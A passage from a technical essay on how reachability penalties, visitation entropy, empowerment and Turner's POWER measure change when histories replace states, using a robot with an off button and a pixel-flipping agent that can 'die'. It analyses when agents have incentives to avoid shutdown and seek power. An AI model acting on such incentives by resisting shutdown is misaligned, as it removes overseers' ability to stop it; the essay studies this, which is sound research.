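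A noisy panel reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Suppose each reading is right with probability q, where q is at least ½. After one reading of 1, the robot's probability that w = 1 is q. Let p be the chance that this probability returns to ½ if the robot keeps reading. If it never returns, it approaches 1. The robot's expected future belief equals its current belief, so ½p + 1 − p = q, which gives p = 2(1 − q). This is 1 for a useless panel, 0.4 for one that is right 80% of the time, and 0 for a perfect one, so a reading appears less reversible the more the robot learns from it.

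### A theorem that needs states to recur

Relative reachability is a penalty that someone chose to define over states. Theorems can depend on recurring states as well.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode the transition probabilities of its environment, in the sense that someone who can query its policy can work them out. They assume that the environment is finite, has at least two actions and has transition probabilities that don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy, which may depend on its whole history and on the goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to a certain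 depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The can-collecting robot shows how the proof works. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a search on a high charge leaves the charge low. We start the robot on a low charge and give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can wait on its first step, and must then see the charge drop in at most k of its next N searches from high. Or it can recharge first, and must then see the charge drop in more than k of them. The number of drops has a binomial distribution, so a perfect agent chooses the alternative that is more likely to succeed. If p = 0.3 and N = 100, it recharges first when k = 20 and waits first when k = 40. We raise k one step at a time until the robot switches from recharging to waiting. That value of k is the median of the distribution, which is close to 30, and dividing it by 100 gives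 an estimate of p.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues bound the resulting error by

√(p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)))

for goals of depth 2N + 1. With N = 100, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth. They also tested a simplified procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n.

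Repetition is essential because, as Richens and colleagues show, an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. To get N trials of the same transition, the agent must return to the same state N times. Every state is reachable from every other, so each attempt to return has some chance of success. Because the agent can keep trying, it can return with probability 1.

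A history MDP is infinite, and no history can be reached from its own continuations, so two of the theorem's assumptions fail. The counting argument also fails, because a history-action pair occurs at most once and a goal that requires two occurrences has probability 0. The can-collecting robot still knows as much as it did before. Its policy was already a function of histories, and "at most 30 drops in 100 searches" still describes a set of histories. The theorem fails only if the modeller requires each subgoal to specify a particular state of the history MDP.

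The panel problem is harder because its latent states can't all reach one another, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either. If the robot were occasionally switched back on and w redrawn, every latent state could recur. But the robot still wouldn't see w, and Richens and colleagues leave the partially observed case open.

### Goals over latent states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only observations and may randomise. The policy depends on the history of actions and observations, while the goals still refer to latent states. Those states must be finite in number and all reachable from one another. For goals of depth 2N + 1 and δ < ½, the error is at most

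√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With the same numbers, this comes to about 0.08 instead of 0.05. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible probability of success for every k, and its choices reveal nothing.

In the proof, the agent acts at random after its first step. In a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, such an agent keeps returning to any given state and trying any given action there. Each time, the relevant transition occurs with probability p, so the count is binomial, as it would be for an agent that could see everything. Since seeing the state could not improve the odds, acting at random is optimal for these goals, even though the agent doesn't use its observations.

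As a result, the theorem holds even when all states look alike. An agent that can never tell where it is must still encode the transition probabilities if it is nearly optimal on these goals. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and points out that the agent reasons only on the first step, when it decides which count is more likely. It may then achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. The argument also assumes that there is no time pressure. Cifuentes warns that if slow success counted for less, wandering at random might no longer be optimal and the result might be false.

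Cifuentes remarks that the result fails if goals refer to observations rather than latent states. When all states look alike, whether the agent meets such a goal depends only on its own actions. The best policy is then the same for every set of transition probabilities, so nobody could recover the probabilities from it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) argues similarly that under partial observation, different latent dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on all goals of limited depth, so good performance doesn't determine the transition probabilities without further assumptions. It therefore defines its test goals over the agent's predictions. The apparent contradiction between the two papers seems to come from their different goals. Cifuentes lets someone who can see the latent states judge whether the agent has succeeded, which supplies the information missing from the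 observations.

This fits the earlier test for incentive concepts. The outcomes in Cifuentes's theorem are sequences of latent states and actions, fixed before anyone decides how to describe the agent's situation. His result still holds when histories replace states, but not when the outcomes change.

### What the repairs assume

The same remedy can be applied to reachability. We can ask whether the agent can reach some history in a set, such as all those that end with the robot switched off, instead of one particular history. This version passes the earlier test. If the targets are "in A", "in B" and "off", and the modeller averages results first, reading the panel incurs no penalty and pressing the button at A½ incurs a penalty of 1/3. But someone has to choose the sets, and these three ignore everything except the robot's position, so a robot would incur no penalty for smashing the panel.

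Latent states provide a ready-made list of targets, if the model is correct and includes everything worth protecting. But while computing an optimal policy for reaching a target takes only polynomial time in an MDP, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes, in a POMDP this problem too is undecidable. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) looks for approximations in a restricted class of POMDPs. The modeller can avoid the difficulty by calculating as if the agent saw the latent state, as in the last row of the table, but this assumes abilities the agent lacks. If a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors and the robot may open only one, this calculation gives the prize a reachability of 1, when the true value is ½.

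The comparison also has to hold the agent's memory fixed. In an example from Cifuentes, a policy that remembers its last action reaches a particular state in two steps, while a deterministic policy that reacts only to the current observation never reaches it.

Another option is to treat similar states as interchangeable. For large environments, Krakovna and colleagues propose a version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close to a target, according to some measure of distance. They prove that it reduces to ordinary reachability when only an exact match counts. The proof assumes that the agent can stay at the target after arriving, which is impossible in a history MDP because each history lasts a single step. In a history MDP, the new measure with exact matching is therefore 1 − γᵣ times the old one, and it goes to zero as γᵣ approaches 1. The proposal helps only if the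 designer supplies a distance that merges histories by ignoring most of what they record, for example by treating all histories that end in the same room as identical.

A penalty for side effects needs a coarser grouping of histories than planning does, one that ignores what the agent knows. If the designer merges only histories that lead to the same belief, or to the same predictions about the future, the grouping preserves the information needed for planning. But it still separates a robot that knows w from one that doesn't, so reading the panel still makes some states unreachable.

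Some purposes require taking the agent's knowledge into account. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) considers a drone that has to locate a target on the ground with an imperfect sensor. The drone succeeds when its belief assigns at least a required probability to some position. This goal is a region of belief space, which Xuan and Wang argue is hard to express over latent states. To handle sequences of such goals, they pair the belief with an automaton that tracks progress, much like a reward machine, and maximise the probability of reaching a set of the combined states. The optimal value then needn't be convex in the belief, so standard methods that rely on convexity don't apply.

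A designer could list regions of this kind as targets for a side-effect penalty. If the list includes "at least 90% sure of w" but not "unsure of w", reading the panel incurs no penalty, because the robot at B½ can already reach the first region with certainty. In other cases, the designer wants to prevent the robot from learning something. A household robot may open a private letter and leave the paper as it found it, so a penalty over the physical state would be zero. To penalise the reading, the designer has to include what the robot has read in the state.

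## State visitation and empowerment

Visitation, the share of time an agent spends in each state, depends even more heavily than reachability on whether states recur.

### Visiting every state equally often

Visitation can serve as a goal in its own right, for an agent that has to explore before anyone has given it a reward function. The discounted visitation distribution of a policy is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

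summed over steps t. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) proposes looking for the policy that maximises the entropy of this distribution,

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s).

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Using logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a distribution spread equally over n states has an entropy of log n bits, the highest possible value. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, use long-run shares instead of discounted ones and describe the aim as uniform coverage of the state space.

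Uniform coverage depends on which states are listed. Suppose the panel robot has a long run of fixed length and aims to spread its time evenly over the five latent states. It can't change w, so half of its expected time falls on states with w = 0. Its best plan is to divide its time equally between the rooms for two thirds of the run, press the button, and carry on as before if nothing happens. The resulting distribution over states has an entropy of 2.29 bits. The robot doesn't need the panel, and it switches itself off because D is one more state to cover.

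With beliefs as states, the robot also has to cover A½ and B½. Its best plan, which yields 2.79 bits in total, is to stay ignorant of w for about 29% of the run and then read the panel. If the button works, it divides the remaining time equally between A1, B1 and D. The robot therefore has a reason to read the panel and a reason to delay reading it, neither of which it had when the states were latent.

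*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which maximising visitation entropy keeps an agent from learning about its environment. The agent can choose TEST, which leads to state x₀ in one possible world and to x₁ in the other, or RANDOM, which leads to either state with even odds in both worlds. Both end states are permanent. RANDOM spreads visits more evenly in each world, so an agent that maximises visitation entropy always chooses it and never finds out which world it is in. If entropy were instead measured over belief states, with a prior of even odds on the two worlds, being in x₀ and knowing which world it is would be a different state from being in x₀ and not knowing. The best policy would then choose TEST half the time.

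### When no state recurs

No state occurs twice in the history MDP, so every state's long-run share of visits is zero under every policy, and the long-run version of the objective cannot distinguish between policies.

The discounted version still exists, but it measures something else. To draw a history at random from d, we can draw its length first and then a history of that length. So H(d) is the entropy of the length, which no policy can affect, plus the average entropy of histories of each length. By the chain rule, the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its elements, each conditional on the ones before it. A history alternates between actions and observations, so

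H(d) = c + γ Σ γᵗ [H(aₜ | hₜ) + H(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)],

where c depends only on γ. The first term in the brackets is the randomness of the agent's choice, and the second is the randomness of what it then observes. An objective that was meant to make the agent cover its environment now makes it produce an unpredictable record.

In a deterministic environment, the second term is zero. The first is at most log |A|, and an agent reaches this maximum at every step by choosing its actions uniformly at random. Random action is therefore optimal in every deterministic environment with the same actions, including a building where it hardly ever takes the agent out of the first room.

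The panel problem is itself partly random. With γ = 0.9, the best policy presses the button at A½ with probability 0.37, slightly above one third, because the result of the press adds 1 bit. The robot loses nothing by being switched off, since its record keeps branching three ways. If the panel were broken and showed a fresh coin toss at each reading, every reading would add another bit, and the robot would keep returning to read noise.

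*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) treats the entropy of visits and the entropy of trajectories as separate objectives, and relates the second to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Taking histories as states removes the distinction between the two objectives.

### One run or many

The objective so far is the entropy of expected visits. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, compare it with the expected entropy of the visits in a single run. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If it tosses a coin each time it is in the middle, its expected visits are even, but half of its runs visit the same room twice. An agent that remembers where it has been can explore both rooms in every run.

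A policy that depends only on the state and the time can match the expected visits of any policy that uses its history, at every step. It takes action a in state s at time t with the probability that the original policy takes a when it is in s at time t. Such a policy generally has to randomise. *SEMDICE* (2025) illustrates this with a three-state MDP in which either deterministic choice at one state cuts the agent off from another state. The construction also works on the belief MDP. Expected visits to latent states are averages of expected belief visits, so a randomised policy that depends on the belief and the time can match the expected latent visits of any policy with memory.

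Mutti and colleagues prove that, for a single run, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal, while the best policy without memory does worse whenever it has to randomise. They confirm this in two three-state environments with runs of 9 and 10 steps. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

The proof of optimality uses the history MDP. The reward comes at the end of the run and equals the entropy of the full history's visits to the original states, so standard MDP results guarantee a deterministic optimal policy. The entropy has to be computed over the original states because a run of T steps visits T different histories once each. Entropy over histories would therefore always be log T, and every policy would be optimal.

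### Covering latent states without seeing them

Under partial observation, an agent that wants to cover the latent states can't check whether it is doing so. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, study the simplest substitute, which is to maximise the entropy of observations. If every latent state looks the same, all policies are optimal for the substitute, however badly they cover the latent states. More generally, they prove that

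H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S),

where S is the latent state, X is the observation, and H(X | S) is the average randomness of the sensor. A high observation entropy therefore shows good coverage only if little of it comes from sensor noise.

They also state that H(S) can exceed H(X) by at most the logarithm of the largest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities. This can't be right as stated. If n latent states all produce the same observation, that singular value is √n and the bound is ½ log n, but H(S) exceeds H(X) by log n when an agent visits the states equally often.

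In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) consider a rescue robot that has to search unknown terrain for an injured person. If the robot maximises the entropy of its observations, it might only swing its camera around. They propose instead drawing a state from the robot's belief at each step and maximising the entropy of the states drawn. But the robot can raise this entropy by staying uncertain, which they call the hallucination problem.

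For example, if the panel robot alternates between the rooms without reading the panel, the states drawn from its belief are spread over (A, 0), (A, 1), (B, 0) and (B, 1), so their entropy is about 2 bits. The states it actually visits have an entropy of 1 bit, because w never changes. Reading the panel at the start would lower the score to 1 bit without affecting where the robot goes, so the robot has a reason to leave the panel unread.

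To counter this, Zamboni and colleagues subtract ρ times the total entropy of the beliefs over all steps. If the panel robot stays ignorant for T steps, it loses ρT bits and gains about 1, so reading scores higher if ρ is above roughly 1/T. A larger ρ turns the correction into a reward for certainty, which creates its own incentives. In grids of 25 and 36 cells, the belief-based objectives degraded much less than observation entropy as the observations got worse, and the penalty consistently improved them. Training in a simulator on the true latent entropy still gave the best results in most cases.

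Trajectory entropy can also be defined over latent states. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must earn a required reward while making its path as hard as possible for an outsider to predict. The agent maximises H(S₁, …, S_N), the joint entropy of the latent states. The paper proves that an agent with partial observations can't exceed the maximum for an agent that sees the full state. The entropy of histories has no such limit because it also counts randomness in the sensors, so a panel that shows coin tosses raises the panel robot's maximum history entropy.

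### Empowerment and its target

Formally, empowerment is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the agent's next n actions and whose output is the chosen later variable X:

E(X) = max over p of I(Aⁿ; X), where I(Aⁿ; X) = H(X) − H(X | Aⁿ).

The maximum is over probability distributions p on sequences of n actions that the agent chooses in advance. The mutual information I is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning which actions the agent took.

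*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that when X is the state after n steps and the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. Other choices of X are common. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses future observations as X when the state is hidden.

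In a POMDP, X could be the latent state Sₙ, the belief Bₙ or the history Hₙ. None of these papers ranks the three, but a ranking follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a variable can't increase the information it carries about something else:

E(Sₙ) ≤ E(Bₙ) ≤ E(Hₙ) = n log |A|.

The first inequality holds if the agent's model is correct. Given the agent's belief, the latent state is then independent of the rest of the history, including the actions, so any information the latent state carries about the actions is already in the belief. The second inequality holds because the belief is a function of the history. The last equality holds because the history contains the actions, so the mutual information is the entropy of the action sequence, which is highest when all |A|ⁿ sequences are equally likely.

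The table gives the one-step values for the panel robot in bits, with the next observation as a fourth target.

| Current belief | Latent state | Observation | Belief | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A½ | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| B½ | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| A0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| A1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| B0 or B1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

The value 1.58 is log 3, the maximum for three actions. At B½, *wait* and *act* leave the latent state the same, so the robot can control only which room it is in. But reading the panel changes the robot's belief, so all three actions have distinguishable effects on it. At A½, *wait* and *act* have the same effect on the latent state if w = 0 and different effects if w = 1. Choosing *go* with probability 0.41 and the other two with probability 0.29 each gives the maximum there, log(1 + √2), or 1.27.

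The history column is constant, so a robot that is off has as much empowerment over its history as one that is running (15.8 bits over ten steps). In this problem, empowerment over latent states cannot exceed log 5, or 2.32 bits, however many steps the robot has.

The effect of knowledge on empowerment also depends on the target. Telling the robot w at A½ would raise its empowerment over the latent state from 1.27 to an average of 1.29, but lower its empowerment over its belief from 1.58 to 1.29. For a fixed distribution over actions, mutual information is convex in the channel's probabilities, which are averages over the latent states the agent might be in. Giving the agent information about the latent state therefore never lowers its empowerment over latent states on average, just as it never lowers the optimal value. It can lower average empowerment over beliefs, because an agent that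 already knows w can no longer change its belief by learning w.

Observations don't fit into the ranking. At A½ the robot has less influence over its next observation than over the latent state. At B0 it has more influence over the observation than over the state or its belief, because it can make the panel's reading appear at will. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) studies deterministic environments in which actions affect observations only by changing the environment's state. In those environments, empowerment over observations can't exceed empowerment over states, and the two are equal only if the states reached under the best action distribution all produce different observations. Reading the panel changes the observation without changing the state, so that result doesn't apply to it.

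### Empowerment without a state

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define empowerment without mentioning a state at all. For them an agent is any function from histories to probabilities of actions, and an environment is any function from histories to probabilities of observations. Neither has to be Markov. Empowerment is the largest value, over a chosen set of agents, of the directed information from actions to observations:

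I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σ I(A₁:ᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

Each term in the directed information is the information that the actions so far carry about the current observation, given the earlier observations. Unlike ordinary mutual information, directed information excludes the influence of observations on the agent's later actions, so the agent's responses to what it sees don't count as control. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) credits this use of directed information to a 2011 work by Capdepuy. Abel and colleagues generalise it to arbitrary windows of time, for instance from the actions in steps 3 to 5 to the observations in steps 4 to 9.

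They say that restricting the set to agents that ignore their observations recovers the original definition, which is true for a single step. Over longer windows, their measure counts every observation, while the original counts only the last. If the agent's first action can light a lamp that goes out on the next step whatever the agent does, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the sequence and none over the final observation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the corresponding point about states, that a measure that covers the full trajectory and lets the agent react is never smaller than one that covers only the endpoint.

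This definition uses only the probabilities of observations given histories, so replacing states with histories does not change it. Because the target excludes the agent's actions, empowerment is not always n log |A|. Once the panel robot is off, it always observes that it is off, so its empowerment is zero. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent is powerless in this sense in an environment that does not respond to its actions.

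They also define plasticity, the influence of observations on actions, and show that an agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment. An agent can't have maximal plasticity and maximal empowerment over the same window. In one example, a mouse can move along a row of rooms with lights. At one end a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and at the other end the mouse fully controls it. Plasticity is highest at the coin-toss end, and empowerment is highest at the other. The entropy of histories is also higher at the coin-toss end, because a light that the mouse controls adds no randomness beyond that of its own actions.

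### Three objectives in a foraging task

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose path entropy as a theory of behaviour. Under their maximum occupancy principle, agents seek to keep as many future paths of actions and states open as they can, and food or money matters only because it lets them continue. They argue that path entropy is the only measure with certain natural properties, such as additivity over time. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the version that weights action entropy and state entropy separately. With equal weights and histories as states, this version is the same objective as discounted visitation entropy, up to the constants c and γ in the formula above.

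*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) applies the principle to a POMDP and compares it with two alternatives. The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy. Arriving at or staying on a source that has food restores 15 units, with total energy capped at 30. Whether a source has food changes at random, and the agent can observe this only when it is at the source. The model's state consists of the agent's position, its energy and its belief about each source, with beliefs rounded to steps of 0.1 so that ordinary dynamic programming works.

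The path-entropy agent maximises

E Σ γᵗ [H(aₜ | sₜ, bₜ) + β H(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | sₜ, bₜ, aₜ)],

where s stands for position and energy, b is the belief and γ = 0.99. In the simulations β is 0, so only the randomness of the agent's actions counts. The second agent follows active inference, a theory on which agents prefer certain states and also seek observations that reveal hidden facts. It prefers all positions and energy levels equally, except that it wants to avoid running out of energy. A parameter d controls how strictly it follows its best option. The third agent maximises its empowerment over what it will observe five steps later.

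The path-entropy agent travels back and forth between the food sources. It moves quite randomly when its energy is above about 15 and heads for food when its energy is lower. At d = 0.8, the active-inference agent's policy is about as random and it lives about as long, but it makes 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the path-entropy agent. The active-inference agent also spends more of its time standing on a source, 41% compared with 26%. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 lengthens its average life from 539 to 4,883 steps, but it then settles at one source and almost never leaves. No value of d produces as many trips as path entropy.

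The empowerment agent also stays near one source, partly because it plans only five steps ahead and the two corners are eight moves apart. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't test a horizon of ten because the number of action sequences grows as 5ⁿ, so the agent's local behaviour may be due more to the horizon than to empowerment.

The results also call for caution because they all come from one small grid. In a second version of the experiments, visiting a source is supposed to affect how quickly it runs out, but with the listed parameter values, a full source empties with probability 0.2 per step whether the agent is there or not. The active-inference results also depend on the cost of death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate that the agent's stated preferences imply a cost of about 1,382, but they use 100. At 1,382 the agent lives much longer and explores much less, while at 0 it can prefer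 starving to being well fed.

### No actions and inert actions

The path-entropy agent has no explicit preference for staying alive. It avoids death because a dead agent in this model has only one action, *stay*. A choice from one option has no entropy, so death is worth 0. A living agent can collect up to ln 5 per step, or about 161 in total with γ = 0.99.

If a dead agent instead kept all five actions but none of them had any effect, choosing among them at random would still earn ln 5 per step, so death would also have a value of 161. Every state would then have the same value, and the optimal policy would be to move at random until the energy ran out. The grid, the food and the agent's body would be unchanged, so the drive to survive comes entirely from how the modeller lists a dead agent's actions.

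The panel robot has three inert actions when it is off. If it maximises the discounted entropy of its actions with γ = 0.9, it is indifferent to being switched off. When it is in A and knows that the button works, it presses the button with probability one third. If it had only one action when off, it would press the button about once in 11,000 opportunities.

Setting β above 0 would restore only part of the effect. The agent would then gain from chance events, which in the foraging task happen when it visits a source and finds out whether there is food. It would have a reason to stay alive as long as chance events kept happening, but not in a deterministic world.

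*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) discusses a milder form of the problem. When several actions lead to the same next state, an agent can choose among them very randomly without reaching any new states. The paper proposes maximising the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. On latent states, this objective is zero for a dead agent, however many actions it has. It fails on histories because every action leaves a different record, so no action is redundant. POWER has the same problem if its reward functions can assign different values to those records.

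Empowerment over latent states or observations is zero in both versions of death. Abel and colleagues mention a poker player who has more influence when she has more chips, because she can make more bets. She leaves the game when she runs out. If she stayed at the table and called out bets that everyone ignored, she would have as many actions as before, but her empowerment would still be zero.

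## Power when histories are the states

If goals can give a different value to every history, a measure of power that averages over goals will rate a switched-off robot as powerful.

### POWER and its formula

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER from V*_R(s), the optimal value of state s when the reward function is R, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

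Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The weights on later rewards, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the discounted sum into a weighted average. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have higher average POWER.

Suppose for the moment that the panel robot can see w, so that the five latent states form an ordinary MDP. Let each state's reward be drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). A robot that is off has no choice, so its POWER is ½. If the button is broken, the robot can pick the better of two rooms, so its POWER is ⅔. In room A with a working button, it can also reach D, so its POWER is ¾. A working off button therefore adds to the robot's POWER until someone presses it, because D might have the highest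 reward. Pressing it lowers the robot's POWER from ¾ to ½.

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If only D ever had a reward, D would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that don't rely on any particular distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour action a over action a′ if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour a as favour a′. They compare the POWER of two states the same way, by counting over the orbit of a distribution over reward functions.

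For example, five different rewards can be assigned to the five latent states in 120 ways. A robot in room A with a working button should press it only if D has a higher reward than both (A, 1) and (B, 1), which is true in 40 of the 120 assignments. In the other 80, it should stay on.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. Whenever D has the highest of the three rewards, swapping its reward with that of (A, 1) gives an arrangement in which the robot should stay on. The swap turns different arrangements into different results, so those that favour the button can't be in the majority. Turner and colleagues extend this to any two actions where the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other. They contain a copy if some exchange of states turns each visitation distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. When the agent maximises its long-run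 average reward, it is enough to compare the states or cycles in which it can end up. Shutdown, represented by a terminal state, is one of these, so if the agent could end up in several others by staying on, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

However, an action that seeks POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with very high values can raise it even when a different action is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an environment where this happens.

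They also acknowledge that the count gives every arrangement equal weight, although designers are more likely to choose some than others. The count also indicates the direction of an incentive but not its strength. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this with money, which helps with many of a person's goals but doesn't give most people sufficient reason to rob a bank.

### Every subtree is alike

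Suppose a deterministic environment has the same |A| actions at every step, and let its histories be the states. Every history then has |A| successors, so the trees below any two histories of the same length are identical in shape.

If the reward of each history is an independent draw from one distribution, V*_R(h) − R(h) has the same distribution at every history of a given length. All these histories then have the same POWER, and each action is equally likely to be the best one. In a run with no last step, even the length makes no difference. (Turner and colleagues define POWER only for finite MDPs, but with bounded rewards and γ < 1 the average still exists.)

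The robot always has three actions, and the panel problem becomes deterministic once the robot knows w or is off. From then on, its POWER over histories is the same in either room and when it is off. With uniform rewards and no last step, this POWER approaches about 0.88 as γ approaches 1, because the robot can choose the best of a rapidly growing number of action sequences. A robot that is off thus has more POWER over histories than a running robot has over latent states, where the maximum was ¾.

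The discount factor also stops mattering for the comparison between actions. In an ordinary MDP with independent rewards, an agent that cares only about the next state has no general reason to keep its options open, but a tendency to do so appears as γ rises. In the history tree, there is no such tendency at any γ. Turner and colleagues prove that two states have nearly equal POWER when γ is close to 1 and each can reach the other in one step, but this result does not apply to histories because no two histories can reach each other.

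This assumes that the list of actions never shrinks. If the robot had only one action when off, a single path would follow each history in which it is off, that history's POWER would fall to ½, and staying on would again leave more options. The game tree of chess is uneven in this way. The computer-chess researchers Beal and Smith found that programs that score positions at random still play better when they look further ahead. A branch with more legal moves is more likely to contain a high random score, so the programs tended to choose positions where their pieces could move freely.

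### Three kinds of goal in one environment

Alexander Turner, the first author of the POWER paper, later compared three kinds of goal in a deterministic environment. An agent looks at a black-and-white image of n × n pixels through a webcam for 50 steps, and each action flips one pixel. If its first action flips pixel 1, it "dies", meaning its later actions no longer affect what it sees. Turner asked, for each kind of goal, whether most goals favour flipping pixel 2 first instead.

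Let u be a utility function that assigns a value to each complete action-observation history. We can pair each history that starts with pixel 1 with the one that starts with pixel 2 and continues with the same actions. Both groups contain (n²)⁴⁹ histories, so none is left over. Let φ·u be u with the values swapped within each pair. If dying is strictly better than flipping pixel 2 under u, it is strictly worse under φ·u, and vice versa. Applying φ twice gives back u, so φ matches each variant of u that favours dying with exactly one that favours flipping pixel 2. There are therefore equally many of both.

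This tie is between two particular actions. In a four-pixel image, death is still the wrong choice for a random goal of this kind three times out of four, because three of the four possible first actions avoid it.

The result is very different if a goal can depend only on what the agent sees. Dying leaves one possible sequence of images, while flipping pixel 2 leaves (n²)⁴⁹. A scaling law converts these counts into a share of the orbit. Suppose one action allows only the outcome d, and another allows k other outcomes. Take any utility function for which d is strictly the best of these. Swapping the value of d with that of any one of the k others gives a variant that strictly favours the second action, so each such function has k variants. No variant arises from two different starting functions, because swapping the best outcome back with d recovers the original. The functions that favour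 the second action therefore outnumber those that favour the first by at least k to 1, and at least k/(k + 1) of the orbit favours the second action or is indifferent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version.

For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, k is 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, so at most about one variant in 10¹⁹⁶ strictly favours dying over flipping pixel 2.

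For the third kind of goal, Turner treats the environment as an MDP whose state consists of the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its last state forever and maximises its average reward, so only that state matters. With a four-pixel image, dying leads to one final state, and surviving can lead to eight. This is because the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 steps the number of pixels that differ from the original image is always even, which is true of only eight of the 16 possible images. At least 8/9 of each orbit therefore favours survival. Turner counts all 16 images as final states for a surviving agent and so gives the fraction as 16/17.

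| What a goal can give a value to (four pixels) | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Share of an orbit for flipping pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half of the strict preferences |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | At least 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |

Turner describes the tendency as nonexistent for action-observation histories, strong for observation histories and moderate for states. For states, the strength depends on how many final states are possible. It is moderate for an image of four pixels, but an image of 100 × 100 pixels has about 10¹³³ possible final versions, so nearly every variant of a state-based goal also favours survival.

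The panel robot shows the same pattern. Suppose it is in A, knows that the button works and has ten steps left. Pressing the button and waiting each leave 3⁹ = 19,683 complete histories, so neither has an advantage. If goals depend only on observations, pressing leaves only one observation sequence, in which the robot sees at every step that it is off. Waiting leaves 5,169, so at least 5,169 in every 5,170 variants favour waiting or are indifferent.

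The three cases have the same environment, agent memory and available actions. They differ in which outcomes can have different values under a goal. If goals depend only on the sequence of images, the count is the same whether a modeller uses images or full histories as states. So by the earlier test, the history reduction alone does not remove the tendency to avoid death. The tendency disappears when the modeller also allows goals that assign an independent value to every history.

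Most of the functions counted in the first row of the table are arbitrary lists of values that no designer would write down. Giving more weight to simple functions would change the count, but it would not necessarily restore the tendency, since a short rule can reward any chosen action at any chosen step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that power doesn't rank every pair of options in general, and in the regular tree the environment's structure gives no ranking.

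If a webcam image also showed the agent's last action, observation histories would become action-observation histories. Researchers disagree about whether recording actions this way would remove an incentive or only stop it from being counted.

### Worlds that keep their own record

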